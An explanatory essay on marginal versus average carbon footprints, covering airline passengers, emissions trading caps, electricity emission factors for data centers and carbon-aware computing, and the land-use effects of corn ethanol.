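In a conference paper on aircraft size, Givoni and Rietveld cite an estimate by Schipper and colleagues (2002) that 10 percent more passengers go with about 7.5 percent more flights (an elasticity of about 0.75). If planes stay equally full, they must also get about 2.5 percent larger.

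With 150 passengers per flight, an elasticity of 0.75 makes p equal to 0.75/150, or 1 in 200, and w + pE comes to 119 kg. But the formula holds E constant, and larger planes burn more fuel. If E rises in proportion to the size of the plane, the extra size adds 0.25 × 128 = 32 kg, which brings the total back to the average of 151 kg. Proportionality is a fair approximation, since Steinegger finds similar fuel use per passenger on the A320, the A330 and the A380, although the A380 is several times as large as the A320.

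Airlines prefer to add flights because travelers dislike waiting. Givoni and Rietveld explain that more frequent service shortens the gap between when a passenger wants to leave and the nearest departure, which helps an airline compete. This complicates the estimate, because better timetables attract passengers, so some of the link between passengers and flights may run in that direction. Budolfson's objection also casts doubt on the assumption that planes stay equally full. Still, an elasticity of 0.75 is far from zero, and p would have to be near zero if only the added weight mattered.

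In the second model in the Marginal Revolution reply, airports may have too few gates for more flights, so airlines mostly raise fares when demand goes up. One more booking then prices out another traveler, and the newcomer's weight replaces that person's, so even w largely disappears. The size of this effect depends on how sensitive the other travelers are to price. CE Delft (2026), a Dutch consultancy, describes occasional leisure trips as relatively price sensitive, partly because people on holiday can go somewhere else. If one extra booking drives away 0.4 other passengers, the route carries 0.6 more people, and the expected effect is 0.6 × (w + pE), or 91 kg on the proportional assumption. The people who stay away may drive or fly from another airport instead, and a full consequential account would include those emissions.

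### Small airports and large hubs

Researchers have also estimated marginal footprints for actual routes. A team at the annual conference of the Canadian Transportation Research Forum (CTRF, 2025) presented emission factors for US domestic flights to the same destinations from airports within driving distance of each other. They applied a physical model of fuel use to public airline operations data and compared each route's average emission factor with a marginal one that captures the effect of changing demand.

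| Compared with routes from large hubs | Average factor | Marginal factor |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from medium hubs | 18–40% higher | 36–65% higher |
| Routes from small hubs | 27–50% higher | 63–105% higher |

Average and marginal factors both favor the large hub, but the gap is much wider under marginal factors. The team concludes that average factors considerably understate the emissions a traveler saves by choosing it.

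The percentages alone do not establish this. They compare marginal factors with each other, but the saving in kilograms also depends on how large those factors are. Suppose the average factor from a large hub is 100 kg, so that the average saving over a small hub is 27 to 50 kg. If the marginal factor from the large hub is 80 kg, the marginal saving is 50 to 84 kg and the conclusion is right. If the marginal factor is only 30 kg, the marginal saving is 19 to 32 kg, so the average figures overstate it. The two savings are about equal when the marginal factor is a little under half the average. The factors also cover only the flights, so a traveler who drives three hours to the hub has to subtract the car's emissions from the saving.

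Yirgu's 2023 University of British Columbia thesis, *Long-distance airport choices, and their implications for aviation emissions*, reports matching results, with emission factors 18 to 105 percent higher from small and medium airports than from large hubs. Yirgu also finds that emissions on all these routes respond little to price, and concludes that price-based policies have no measurable direct effect on emissions from flying. This could mean that airlines keep flying when travelers stay away, which would imply a low p, or that higher fares deter few travelers, which would not.

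### What flight calculators show

Flight calculators, including the ones on booking websites, normally give an average footprint. They usually estimate the fuel for the distance and type of plane, subtract a share for any freight, and divide the rest among the passengers. If the A320 in the example has 180 seats and the calculator divides by seats, each passenger gets 126 kg. With only 150 people on board, those shares add up to 18.9 of the flight's 22.7 tonnes, because the empty seats' share is not assigned to anyone. Dividing by the number of passengers instead makes the footprints add up to the full total.

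If a plane has more than one cabin, the calculator also needs a rule for allocating emissions between cabins. Suppose 20 of the 150 passengers are in business class, where a seat takes up twice as much floor space as an economy seat and costs four times as much.

| Allocation rule | Economy passenger | Business passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 151 kg | 151 kg |
| Floor space | 133 kg | 267 kg |
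| Fare | 108 kg | 432 kg |

All three rules assign the whole 22.7 tonnes. Allocation by floor space has a physical justification, since an airline that installs wider seats needs more flights to carry the same number of people. Allocation by fare has more to do with why the plane flies, since an airline schedules a flight because it expects to make money from it. A business passenger who brings in four times the revenue therefore probably influences the schedule more than someone who buys a cheap seat at the last minute. The profit left after the cost of serving the passenger matters more than the fare, but outsiders don't know that profit.

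The calculators do show differences between flights. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2021) compared itineraries on 20 popular US domestic routes in 2019. On average, the itinerary with the lowest emissions on a route could emit 63 percent less CO2 than the one with the highest, and 22 percent less than the route average.

Travelers seem to take some notice when a website displays these figures. Economists writing in the magazine Resources studied flight bookings between large US metropolitan areas from 2018 to 2022. Skyscanner began to show emissions in April 2019, and by 2022 seven comparison websites did so. These websites are more popular in some states than in others, so the economists could check whether bookings shifted more toward lower-emission itineraries where more people saw the figures. They controlled for fares, layovers and aircraft type, and calculated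 emissions with the Travel Impact Model, an open-source method that several major booking platforms use.

They found that travelers became about 22 percent more responsive to differences in emissions. Travelers were willing to pay about $33 more than before per ton of CO2 avoided, or roughly $15 on an itinerary that saved half a ton. The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the pandemic fell in the middle of the study period and changed who was flying and why.

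If a traveler switches from a flight with a displayed footprint of 190 kg to one with 120 kg, both planes still take off, and total emissions change only by the difference in what the traveler's weight adds on each flight. The economists acknowledge that greater demand for cleaner flights does not by itself cut emissions in the short run. In the longer run, it may affect which planes and routes are profitable. The displayed saving of 70 kg is a good forecast only if each airline adjusts its flights in proportion to its passenger numbers.

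### Flying under an emissions cap

The calculation so far assumes that an extra tonne emitted by a plane adds a tonne to the atmosphere, which isn't true under a binding cap on emissions. The EU's Emissions Trading System limits the total emissions of the companies it covers, which can buy and sell allowances (Fageda and Oesingmann 2025). If an airline emits one more tonne, it needs one more allowance, and when the total is fixed, another company has to emit a tonne less. The passenger's marginal footprint is then zero, whatever the values of w, p and E.

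Finnveden (2008), in *A world with CO2 caps*, made this argument about electricity and extended it to other products of capped industries, such as metal and paper. Finnveden points out the awkward consequence that, in a consequential assessment, it may look as if nothing we do matters. Products with very different attributional footprints can all get the same result. The passenger on the 2,000 km flight still has an average footprint of 151 kg, and a calculator will still show that figure.

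The marginal footprint is zero only if the cap binds. When companies hold more allowances than they will ever need, an extra flight uses up a spare one and nobody else has to cut back. The supply of allowances also has to be independent of demand, but since 2019 the EU has withdrawn some surplus allowances from the market, so a canceled flight may slightly reduce the supply. Finnveden mentions that lower emissions today could also make it easier for politicians to tighten the cap later, but considers such effects hard to predict. For electricity, Finnveden advised calculating one scenario with high emissions and one with low or none, which would be reasonable for flights as well.

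The cap must also cover the flight. In its study of extending the EU system to more flights, CE Delft considers return trips on which only the departing leg carries a carbon price. If such a trip is 2,000 km each way and p is 1/150, each leg has an expected effect of 151 kg. A binding cap would cancel the effect of the outbound leg but not the return. A cap on CO2 also does not cover contrails, the ice clouds that form behind planes and warm the climate. An extra passenger's weight makes little difference to contrails, but an extra flight creates new ones.

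Robeyns (2019), in *A moral puzzle on individual climate action*, recounts a riddle from the philosopher Marc Davidson, who had to travel from Amsterdam to Venice. The train cost about €200 and emitted 0.04 tonnes of CO2. The plane cost €40 and emitted 0.15 tonnes, and the €160 saved would buy EU allowances for 8 tonnes, which Davidson could destroy. On these figures, flying and destroying the allowances would result in net emissions of minus 7.85 tonnes, compared with 0.04 tonnes for the train.

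If the cap binds and covers both journeys, neither journey changes total emissions, and the comparison is minus 8 tonnes against zero. The whole benefit comes from destroying the allowances, which Davidson could also do after a train ride or without leaving home, given another €160. Robeyns was not sure that destroying allowances would work, because a shortage might pressure the authorities to issue more, and suspected that the money would achieve more if it went to climate protesters.

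## Which power plants respond to extra electricity demand?

A power grid has to supply as much electricity as people use at every moment, so when someone switches on a computer, a power plant has to produce more. Grid operators generally start with the plants that cost least to run and add more expensive ones as demand rises. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run, so they usually produce all they can whether or not the computer is on. The extra electricity more often comes from a plant that burns gas or coal, even where most of the supply is clean.

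An emission factor is the amount of emissions per unit of activity, usually measured for electricity in grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). Like a footprint, it can be average or marginal. A marginal factor can be short-run, where only the use of existing plants changes, or long-run, where companies have also had time to build or close plants.

### A small grid in numbers

Suppose a grid has 200 megawatts (MW) of wind power and 400 MW of nuclear power, neither of which emits CO2 when running. It also has 300 MW of gas plants, which emit 400 g of CO2 per kWh, and 300 MW of coal plants, which emit 900 g per kWh. For simplicity, assume that the wind never drops and that gas plants cost less to run than coal plants.

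| Demand | Plants running | CO2 per hour | Average factor | Short-run marginal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 MW | Wind and nuclear, 50 MW to spare | 0 t | 0 g/kWh | 0 g/kWh |
| 750 MW | Wind, nuclear, 150 MW of gas | 60 t | 80 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh |
| 1,000 MW | Wind, nuclear, 300 MW of gas, 100 MW of coal | 210 t | 210 g/kWh | 900 g/kWh |

In the busiest hours, 60 percent of the electricity is clean, but an extra kilowatt-hour comes entirely from coal. If the three kinds of hour are equally common, the grid emits 270 tonnes for every 2,300 megawatt-hours, so its average factor is 117 g/kWh. For a machine that runs around the clock, the short-run marginal factor is 433 g/kWh, the mean of the marginal factors for the three kinds of hour (0, 400 and 900 g/kWh).

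Now suppose a data center adds 10 MW of constant demand and stays for decades. Prices rise a little, and an investor builds more wind turbines. If the new turbines supply 60 percent of the data center's electricity and gas plants supply the rest, the long-run marginal factor is 0.4 × 400 = 160 g/kWh. The data center uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so its annual footprint is about 10,300 tonnes with the average factor, 38,000 tonnes with the short-run factor and 14,000 tonnes with the long-run factor.

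The long-run marginal factor can be higher than the short-run one. If the data center's demand keeps an old coal plant from closing, the long-run factor could be 900 g/kWh. Ekvall finds the popular name "built margin" a little misleading because some of the plants on that margin would otherwise have closed.

Short-run effects are changes in how existing plants run, and long-run effects are changes in which plants companies build or close, regardless of the date. In Ekvall's example, electricity use in 2020 may have long-run effects by changing which plants companies build between 2025 and 2035, while electricity use in 2050 has short-run effects in 2050. Extra demand has both kinds of effect, because existing plants generate more first and investment follows, which then changes how the older plants run. Ekvall considers the long-run effects typically more important for the environment, because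 building or closing a plant has effects for many years.

### Estimates from past hours

One way to estimate a marginal factor is to look at what happened to emissions in past hours when demand was higher. Holland, Kotchen and colleagues (2022), in *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity*, did this for 2010 to 2019. They treated the country as three large grids (East, West and Texas), since most electricity trading happens within them, and fitted an equation of roughly this form to each:

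emissions in an hour = β × demand in that hour + month effect + time-of-day effect + error

The coefficient β is the marginal factor. The month and time-of-day effects remove predictable patterns, such as the difference between a typical night and a typical afternoon. The remaining variation comes mostly from unexpected demand, as on an unusually hot day.

Holland and colleagues found that average emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 28 percent over the decade while marginal emissions rose by 7 percent. Marginal emissions rose by 6 percent in the East and 15 percent in the West, and had no clear trend in Texas. Over the same period, coal generation fell by 48 percent, gas generation rose by 58 percent, and wind and solar grew from 2 to 9 percent of the supply.

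On the small grid, the two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose coal is at first cheaper than gas. With demand at 1,000 MW, the operator runs all 300 MW of coal and 100 MW of gas, so the average is 310 g/kWh and the marginal factor is 400. Then gas becomes cheaper, and the operator runs 300 MW of gas and 100 MW of coal. The average falls to 210, but coal now responds to extra demand, so the marginal factor rises to 900. A similar but smaller change happened in the United States. Andrew Yates, one of the four economists, told Utility Dive that coal replaced gas as the marginal fuel more often in 2019 than in 2010. Coal plants also ran at lower output, which made them less efficient.

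Holland and colleagues studied the Biden administration's target for half of new vehicles to be electric by 2030. They calculated that, without much larger changes to the grid, extra power plant emissions would cancel more than half of the emissions avoided by burning less gasoline. Using average emission factors would have overstated the net reduction by 27 to 114 percent.

A regression needs no assumptions about how power companies behave or which transmission lines are working, because the data already reflect those effects. But it estimates only the short-run margin, which is how existing power plants respond to changes in demand such as an unexpectedly hot afternoon. The electric cars would be on the road for years, long enough that power companies might build new plants to supply them.

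### Models that run the grid

A dispatch model is a computer simulation that finds the cheapest way to meet a grid's demand in each hour, given each plant's running costs and limits. An analyst can raise demand slightly, run the model again and see which plants produce more. Unlike a regression, this works for a grid that does not exist yet, but Holland and colleagues point out that the analyst has to make assumptions about companies' behavior, the information they have and the transmission lines available to them.

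Some grid operators publish marginal emission factors for the plants they use. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's *2012-2016 CO2, SO2 and NOX Emission Rates* (2017) gives average CO2 emissions of 495 g/kWh (1,092 pounds per megawatt-hour) for 2012. The marginal factor was 688 g/kWh during weekday peak hours and 635 g/kWh at other times. The marginal plants can change quickly. According to PJM's *Emissions* page, a change in dispatch, for example to keep the system reliable, may put different plants on the margin.

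### Models that build and close plants

Estimating the long-run margin also requires modeling which plants will be built and closed. In *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, Gagnon and Cole (2022) did this with ReEDS, a model used at a US government laboratory. They tested 31 hypothetical electricity loads, some mainly in the daytime, some mainly at night and some constant. For each, they ran the model over 20 years from 2024 with and without the load, and took the difference in emissions as the true effect. Most loads caused emissions of 200 to 500 g/kWh. The highest figure was 644, and one load reduced total emissions.

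They then checked how well each kind of emission factor predicted these results. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Emission factor | Error with first-year data for average and short-run factors | Error with 20-year projections for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal | 131 g/kWh | 131 g/kWh |
| Average | 201 g/kWh | 174 g/kWh |
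| Short-run marginal | 476 g/kWh | 376 g/kWh |

The short-run factor was too high for every load because it was calculated as if existing gas and coal plants would supply nearly all the extra electricity. In the model, new wind and solar plants supplied much of it. Projecting the factor 20 years ahead reduced the error only somewhat, because the projection included plants that companies would build anyway but not those they would build in response to the new load.

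The average factor did better partly by luck. It gave too much weight to hydropower and nuclear power and too little to wind and solar, and the errors roughly canceled. Average factors also wrongly made night use look cleaner, because nuclear plants and dams supply a larger share of electricity at night. In the model, however, daytime use caused lower emissions because it led companies to build solar plants, and some of their output also helped in other hours.

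However, the comparison somewhat favored the long-run factor, because ReEDS produced both that factor and the "true" effects used to test it. The results show that the factor summarizes the model well, but not whether the real grid will develop as the model projects. The case against the short-run factor is stronger, because that factor leaves out new construction by definition.

*Short-Run Marginal Emission Rates Omit Important Impacts of Electric-Sector Interventions* (2022), a letter to the journal that published the study by Holland and colleagues, makes the same objection. *Economy-wide evaluation of CO2 and air quality impacts of electrification* used another model in which plants can be built and closed, and found that electrification lowers CO2 emissions even without a national climate policy. Holland and colleagues also expected a net reduction from electric cars, so the disagreement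 is mainly about the size of the reduction.

The same laboratory publishes long-run factors in a dataset called Cambium. Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation*. They run both ReEDS and a dispatch model twice for each future year, the second time with 5 percent more demand (1 percent for 2025). They trace the additional generation to the regions that use it, work out which plants charged any batteries involved, and adjust for state clean-energy rules and losses in local power lines.

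If extra demand leads to a new solar plant, and that plant leads a coal plant to run less in some other hour, one step of the method drops that decrease instead of crediting it to the extra demand. Gagnon and colleagues think further research could fix this. They also warn against using Cambium as the only basis for a decision, or to make decisions in real time.

Cambium's results also depend heavily on policy. The 2024 edition, which NLR's *Cambium* page still listed as the latest in December 2025, assumes the policies of August 2024, including federal tax credits for clean power. Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar in July 2025. Extra demand may therefore lead to less new wind and solar than the dataset predicts, which would make its long-run factors too low.

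### The five-step procedure

Few people who assess a product can run a model of the national grid. Bo Weidema and co-authors proposed a simpler procedure, which Ekvall sets out as five questions:

1. Is the short run or the long run relevant?
2. Which market does the change affect?
3. Is demand in that market rising or falling? If it is falling faster than plants wear out, the long-run effect is on which existing plants close. Otherwise it is on which new plants companies build.
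4. Which technologies can adjust their output to demand?
5. Which of these will respond? For new construction, it is the cheapest to expand. For closures, it is the most expensive to run.

A new data center in PJM's territory will operate for decades, so the long run is relevant, and the market is PJM's. Demand there is rising, by 3.4 percent in 2025 according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), so the affected plants are new ones. The fourth question excludes technologies that can't expand in response to demand, such as hydropower where no suitable rivers remain, or wind farms that a state would order anyway. Suppose this leaves solar and gas. The emissions figure is then 400 g/kWh if gas is slightly cheaper and zero if solar is.

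A small change in price shouldn't change the real effect that much, since companies would probably build some of each type of plant. Ekvall attributes the problem to the procedure's simplifications: it treats a technology as either fully flexible or not flexible at all, assumes that companies decide only on cost, separates markets that influence one another, and considers either the short run or the long run but never both. The procedure is more useful for choosing an assumption systematically than for finding out which plant will respond.

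Ekvall offers two other shortcuts. An analyst can use the mix of plants that companies plan to build and close, though these plans often change. Or the analyst can assume that new gas plants meet the extra demand, then repeat the calculation with old coal and old nuclear plants, which are near opposite extremes for several environmental impacts.

### More recent figures

The average emissions rate of US electricity has continued to fall. It was 0.86 pounds (390 g) per kilowatt-hour in 2019, according to Holland and colleagues. TVA, a federal power company, cites a government figure for the 2023 US average that converts to 350 g/kWh. TVA's own average for 2025 was 327 g/kWh.

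Many recent marginal factors come from WattTime, an organization that estimates them every five minutes. Chen and Zong (2026), in *CATS*, averaged its figures for 2022 to 2024 in regions with data centers. Converted from pounds, some of them are:

| Region | Short-run marginal factor |
|---|---|
| Northern California | 339 g/kWh |
| France | 384 g/kWh |
| United Kingdom | 421 g/kWh |
| Abilene, Texas | 499 g/kWh |
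| Memphis, Tennessee (TVA) | 534 g/kWh |
| PJM, Washington, D.C. area | about 567 g/kWh |
| Germany | 775 g/kWh |
| Sweden | 787 g/kWh |

Memphis, where the AI company xAI has a large data center, has a marginal factor more than 60 percent above TVA's 2025 average. Sweden gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, nuclear plants and wind, yet its marginal factor is slightly higher than Germany's. Trade is one possible reason. If Swedes use more hydropower at home, less is left for export, and a coal or gas plant abroad may have to make up the difference.

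These factors are also model estimates, so they can change when the model does. WattTime released a new North American model in March 2026 and recalculated past values with it.

Average factors are easier to calculate, but they can differ between sources too. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives 535 g/kWh for PJM in 2023, but also reports that gas supplied 45.5 percent of PJM's electricity and coal 13.8 percent. At typical rates of about 400 g/kWh for gas and 1,000 g/kWh for coal, this mix would emit around 320 g/kWh. The 535 figure therefore looks too high and makes the gap between PJM's average and marginal factors seem smaller than it probably is.

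### When should computing jobs run?

Many computing jobs can wait a few hours or run in another city. Carbon-aware scheduling moves them to times and places where electricity causes lower emissions. The scheduler needs an emission factor for each option, and researchers disagree about which kind to use.

Scheduling by average factors can move a job to a grid where it causes more emissions. For example, two copies of the small grid could both have demand of 1,000 MW. Coal is cheaper in the first, so its average is 310 g/kWh and its marginal factor is 400. Gas is cheaper in the second, so its average is 210 and its marginal factor is 900. A scheduler that follows averages moves a 10 megawatt-hour job from the first grid to the second and reports a 1-tonne cut in emissions. The move cuts emissions from gas plants in the first grid by 4 tonnes but raises emissions from coal plants in the second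 by 9 tonnes, so total emissions rise by 5 tonnes.

*Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) uses only marginal emissions factors to decide where to send requests to AI language models. It cites the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which recommends consequential methods for estimating the effect of such a decision.

Chen and Zong make the same choice in CATS, a simulator for scheduling AI jobs. They measured the running time and energy use of six kinds of AI task on several types of chip, then simulated a day with 600,000 tasks. The simulated chips were busy 37 percent of the time on average, which left room to move work around. Moving tasks between places cut CO2 by 38.4 percent compared with a scheduler that optimized only for speed. Delaying tasks cut it by 16.1 percent, but 3.27 percent of the tasks missed their service targets.

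Those savings are estimates, since CATS uses WattTime's factors both to schedule the tasks and to calculate the emissions. If a factor is wrong, CATS can schedule a task at a bad time and still calculate a saving.

Nobody can observe what a grid would have done without a particular job, so nobody can check a marginal factor directly, and different models can give very different answers. Wiesner and Kao consider this a serious problem in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025), and quote WattTime's acknowledgment that marginal emissions "are not directly measurable". Electricity Maps, another large provider of grid data, has stopped offering marginal factors. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) had already used average factors because the marginal data seemed too uncertain, and reported that Google's scheduler also used average factors.

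Marginal factors are also harder to forecast. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compares two days one week apart in January 2023. The average factor followed a similar pattern on both days, while the marginal factor varied considerably. This makes it harder to plan the next day's jobs, but the average factor's predictability is of little use if it doesn't measure the emissions those jobs would add.

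Wiesner and Kao's other objection is that a marginal factor doesn't tell the scheduler how much electricity is available at that rate. In the small grid's quiet hours, the factor is zero, but only 50 MW of clean power is going unused. If schedulers move 200 MW of work into one of those hours, the first 50 MW causes no emissions and gas plants supply the other 150. They emit 60 tonnes, so the incremental footprint of the work is 300 g/kWh instead of zero. (Many schedulers following one signal could make this mistake together.)

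Wiesner and Kao would rather have grids report their excess power, meaning power that plants could supply but nobody is using. Their example is an invented grid with solar, gas and coal plants. Between 3 and 8 in the morning, the coal plants produce more than people need because they cannot reduce their output quickly enough. The high marginal factor discourages use during these hours, although a job could run on the excess without burning more fuel. California already publishes hourly figures for the available renewable power that its grid does not use.

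Excess power is a good measure in the hours when a grid has some, but it gives no guidance in other hours. If two grids are both burning fuel to meet extra demand, a scheduler still has to know whether the fuel is gas or coal. Wiesner and Kao agree that averages hide how grids work and that some kind of marginal measure is needed. They object to relying on one number that is hard to check. A scheduler could reasonably use excess power first and then a marginal factor.

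The short-run margin is the right one for a single job tonight, because no company will build a plant in response to that job. It is less suitable for a permanent rule, because a company that always runs its flexible jobs at noon may help to pay for new solar plants, as in Gagnon and Cole's model. It is also questionable for choosing where to build a data center. Chen and Zong use WattTime's short-run factors to argue that half of the 140 data center locations they studied are on grids with medium-high or high emissions. Sweden is one of them, with a factor of 787 g/kWh, but that factor does not include any wind farms that companies might build because of Swedish data centers.

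### Does uncertainty favor the average?

Predicting those wind farms is difficult. Ekvall reports that models of the long-run effects of Swedish electricity use give very different answers depending on future fuel prices and policies, which nobody knows. The answer can also change within one scenario, depending on whether companies are building wind farms to meet demand or for other reasons. In one study of district heating, a small change in heat use completely changed the best long-term plan. Ekvall concludes that the real effects of a slight rise or fall in demand are "basically unknown" and will remain so.

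Some analysts use averages because of this uncertainty, since they can calculate them from published data. Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, replies that a precise average is not necessarily a better guide to the future than a less precise estimate of what will change. A consequential study also doesn't always need a forecast, because analysts can estimate marginal changes from recent data, as Holland and colleagues later did. For decisions about the distant future, past averages are out of date as well.

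Weidema is right that precision is a poor reason to choose the average. An analyst can calculate the small grid's average of 117 g/kWh exactly, but can't tell from it whether a new data center will cause a wind farm to open or a coal plant to stay open. However, a marginal factor is not necessarily better than an average. In Gagnon and Cole's test, the average had less than half the error of the short-run factor, though luck may have played a part. For a 20-year decision, a short-run factor may therefore be a worse choice than the average.

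A range of marginal factors is often enough to make a decision. Using less electricity for the same work lowers emissions or leaves them unchanged, whichever plant responds. Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump could lower or raise emissions, depending on the plant. A boiler emits roughly 220 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, and a typical heat pump delivers three kilowatt-hours of heat for each one of electricity. For each kilowatt-hour of heat, the heat pump causes no emissions if wind supplies the extra electricity, 133 grams if gas plants do, and 300 grams if coal plants at 900 g/kWh do. The heat pump is worse than the boiler only if the marginal factor is above 660 g/kWh, so the owner just needs to know whether the factor is likely to exceed that over the heat pump's lifetime.

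## Can average footprints guide climate policy?

Governments in the United States, Europe and Brazil promote biofuels (fuels made from crops or organic waste) partly because they expect them to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In the early 2000s, most of the evidence came from attributional life-cycle assessments. Analysts added up the average emissions from growing a crop, refining it into fuel and burning it in a car, then compared the total with that for gasoline. They usually found that ethanol made from corn, the main biofuel in the United States, modestly reduced emissions, but a consequential study in 2008 found that it nearly doubled them.

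### Corn ethanol with and without land clearing

In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) started with supply-chain figures from GREET, a widely used life-cycle model from Argonne National Laboratory, and added an estimate of the emissions from clearing land. The figures are in grams of CO2e per megajoule (MJ) of fuel energy, and the totals are slightly off because of rounding.

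| Stage | Gasoline | Corn ethanol |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the crude oil or corn | 4 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 |
| Burning the fuel | 72 | 71 |
| Carbon absorbed by the growing corn | 0 | −62 |
| Supply-chain total | 92 | 74 |
| Land-use change | not included | 104 |
| Total with land-use change | 92 | 177 |

Going by the supply-chain totals, ethanol emits 20 percent less than gasoline. With land-use change, it emits 93 percent more.

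Burning ethanol releases about as much CO2 as burning gasoline, and making ethanol releases much more than making gasoline. The whole saving comes from the 62-gram credit for carbon that the corn absorbed. Searchinger and colleagues object that this credit counts the benefit of using land for fuel but leaves out the emissions caused by diverting the land from its earlier use. The field was probably growing corn before anyone made ethanol from it. If that corn is now made into fuel, farmers somewhere clear forest or grassland to grow replacement feed for livestock. Analysts call this indirect land-use change.

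To estimate it, they used a model of world agriculture to project what happens if the United States produces an extra 56 billion liters of corn ethanol a year by 2016. Making the ethanol takes the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product, distillers' grains, replaces about a third of the lost animal feed. The price of corn rises by 40 percent and US corn exports fall by 62 percent, so farmers in other countries plant more, generally with lower yields. Altogether, 10.8 million hectares of new cropland come into use, including 2.8 million in Brazil.

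Clearing land releases an average of 351 tonnes of CO2e per hectare, or 3.8 billion tonnes in total. Spread over 30 years, that is 126 million tonnes a year. A liter of ethanol contains about 21.2 MJ, so 56 billion liters contain 1.19 trillion MJ. Dividing the annual emissions by this energy gives 106 grams per MJ, close to the 104 in the table. The supply-chain figures alone imply that the extra ethanol cuts emissions by about 21 million tonnes a year, but when land-use change is included, it raises them by about 100 million.

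Searchinger and colleagues spread the one-time emissions from clearing land over 30 years, although the fields can supply ethanol for much longer. Spread over 100 years, the same emissions come to 31 grams per MJ, and ethanol's total is 105 grams, 14 percent above gasoline's. Searchinger and colleagues calculate that ethanol would take 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing. They chose 30 years because emission cuts in that period matter most for avoiding irreversible damage and because many people see ethanol as a bridge to better technologies. A consequential study can therefore involve allocation too, in this case among years rather than products.

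They also tried assumptions much more favorable to ethanol, in which higher yields supply a fifth of the replacement grain, each cleared hectare releases half as much carbon, and better technology doubles the supply-chain saving to 40 percent. Land-use change then adds 104 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 42 grams and the supply-chain saving is 37 grams, so ethanol is still slightly worse than gasoline over 30 years.

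For Brazilian sugarcane, the payback time is 4 years if the cane replaces only tropical grazing land, but it could be 45 years if the displaced ranchers clear rainforest.

### How later estimates moved

The supply-chain saving in the table is only 18 grams, so emissions from land-use change could cancel it even if they were far below 104 grams. Many later estimates are lower. The California Air Resources Board, which regulates fuels in the state, adopted a value of 30 grams for corn ethanol in 2009 and reduced it to 19.8 in 2015. Added to the 74 grams in the table, these values put ethanol's emissions 13 percent and 2 percent above gasoline's. If a refinery cut its supply-chain emissions to 60 grams, its ethanol would have lower emissions than gasoline with either value.

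*Lessons Learned from 18 Years of Arguing About Indirect Land Use Change* (Martin 2025) reports that Argonne's estimates are much lower than California's original ones. Martin directs fuels policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. But Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that corn ethanol produced under the US mandate was probably at least 24 percent more carbon-intensive than gasoline.

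Researchers disagree about what the spread of results means. Finkbeiner writes in *Indirect land use change* (2014) that scholars differ only on whether to call the uncertainty "significant" or "enormous". In a 2013 report, Finkbeiner described the falling values as an "erosion" and argued for keeping them out of carbon footprints. Muñoz, Schmidt and colleagues answered in *Avoiding the streetlight effect* that the newer estimates are also closer together, which suggests that the models are improving.

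That agreement is weaker evidence if the models are related. California and Argonne both used versions of an economic model called GTAP, and Martin cites comparisons suggesting that GTAP's estimates are substantially too low. But *Scientific analysis is essential to assess biofuel policy effects*, by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that results vary even between models with similar assumptions and data.

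Finkbeiner also objects that nobody can observe indirect land-use change. Muñoz and colleagues reply that satellites can detect the clearing of land, and that only its link to a particular crop is unobservable, which is true of many links that life-cycle assessments routinely rely on. Muñoz and colleagues have the better argument, because leaving out land-use change amounts to estimating it at zero, and there is little reason to think zero is the most likely value.

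Finkbeiner also worries about double counting. Suppose sugarcane for ethanol expands over one hectare of pasture, and ranchers clear 0.2 hectares of forest to replace some of the grazing. If the footprints of the ethanol and the beef both include the clearing, together they count 0.4 hectares of lost forest instead of 0.2. Muñoz and colleagues avoid this by dividing the clearing in proportion to the land each product needs. The sugarcane needs 1 of the 1.2 hectares, so they assign 83 percent of the clearing to the ethanol and 17 percent to the beef. The shares add up to 0.2 hectares, but this is allocation. A strictly consequential study of the decision to grow more sugarcane would count all 0.2 hectares, since nobody would have cleared them otherwise.

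### When two footprints give the effect of a policy

Land-use change is one example of a more general problem. In 2014, Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig published *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers*, which explains when comparing two footprints gives the effect of a policy.

Let Aᵢ be the amount of some activity i in a year, such as burning gasoline or raising cattle, and let eᵢ be its emissions per unit. Total emissions are the sum of Aᵢeᵢ over all activities. If a prime (′) marks the values in a world with the policy, the policy changes emissions by

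ΔE = Σ Aᵢ′eᵢ′ − Σ Aᵢeᵢ.

The familiar comparison of two fuels follows from this only after three simplifications. If the policy leaves every emission intensity as it was, then eᵢ′ = eᵢ and

ΔE = Σ (Aᵢ′ − Aᵢ)eᵢ.

If it also leaves every activity outside the fuel market unchanged, all the terms drop out except those for biofuel (b) and gasoline (g):

ΔE = (A_b′ − A_b)e_b + (A_g′ − A_g)e_g.

Finally, if people use the same total amount of fuel energy, x more megajoules of biofuel mean x fewer megajoules of gasoline, and

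ΔE = x(e_b − e_g).

With the supply-chain figures for corn ethanol, this is x × (74 − 92), a saving of 18 grams per MJ. Each simplification is doubtful for ethanol.

Making more ethanol increases total fuel use, because it reduces demand for oil, which lowers the price of oil and leads drivers to use somewhat more of it. If each MJ of ethanol displaces only r MJ of gasoline, emissions change by 74 − 92r grams, which is zero when r is about 0.8. So if people somewhere in the world still burn more than about a fifth of the gasoline that ethanol was supposed to replace, ethanol raises emissions even if nobody clears any land.

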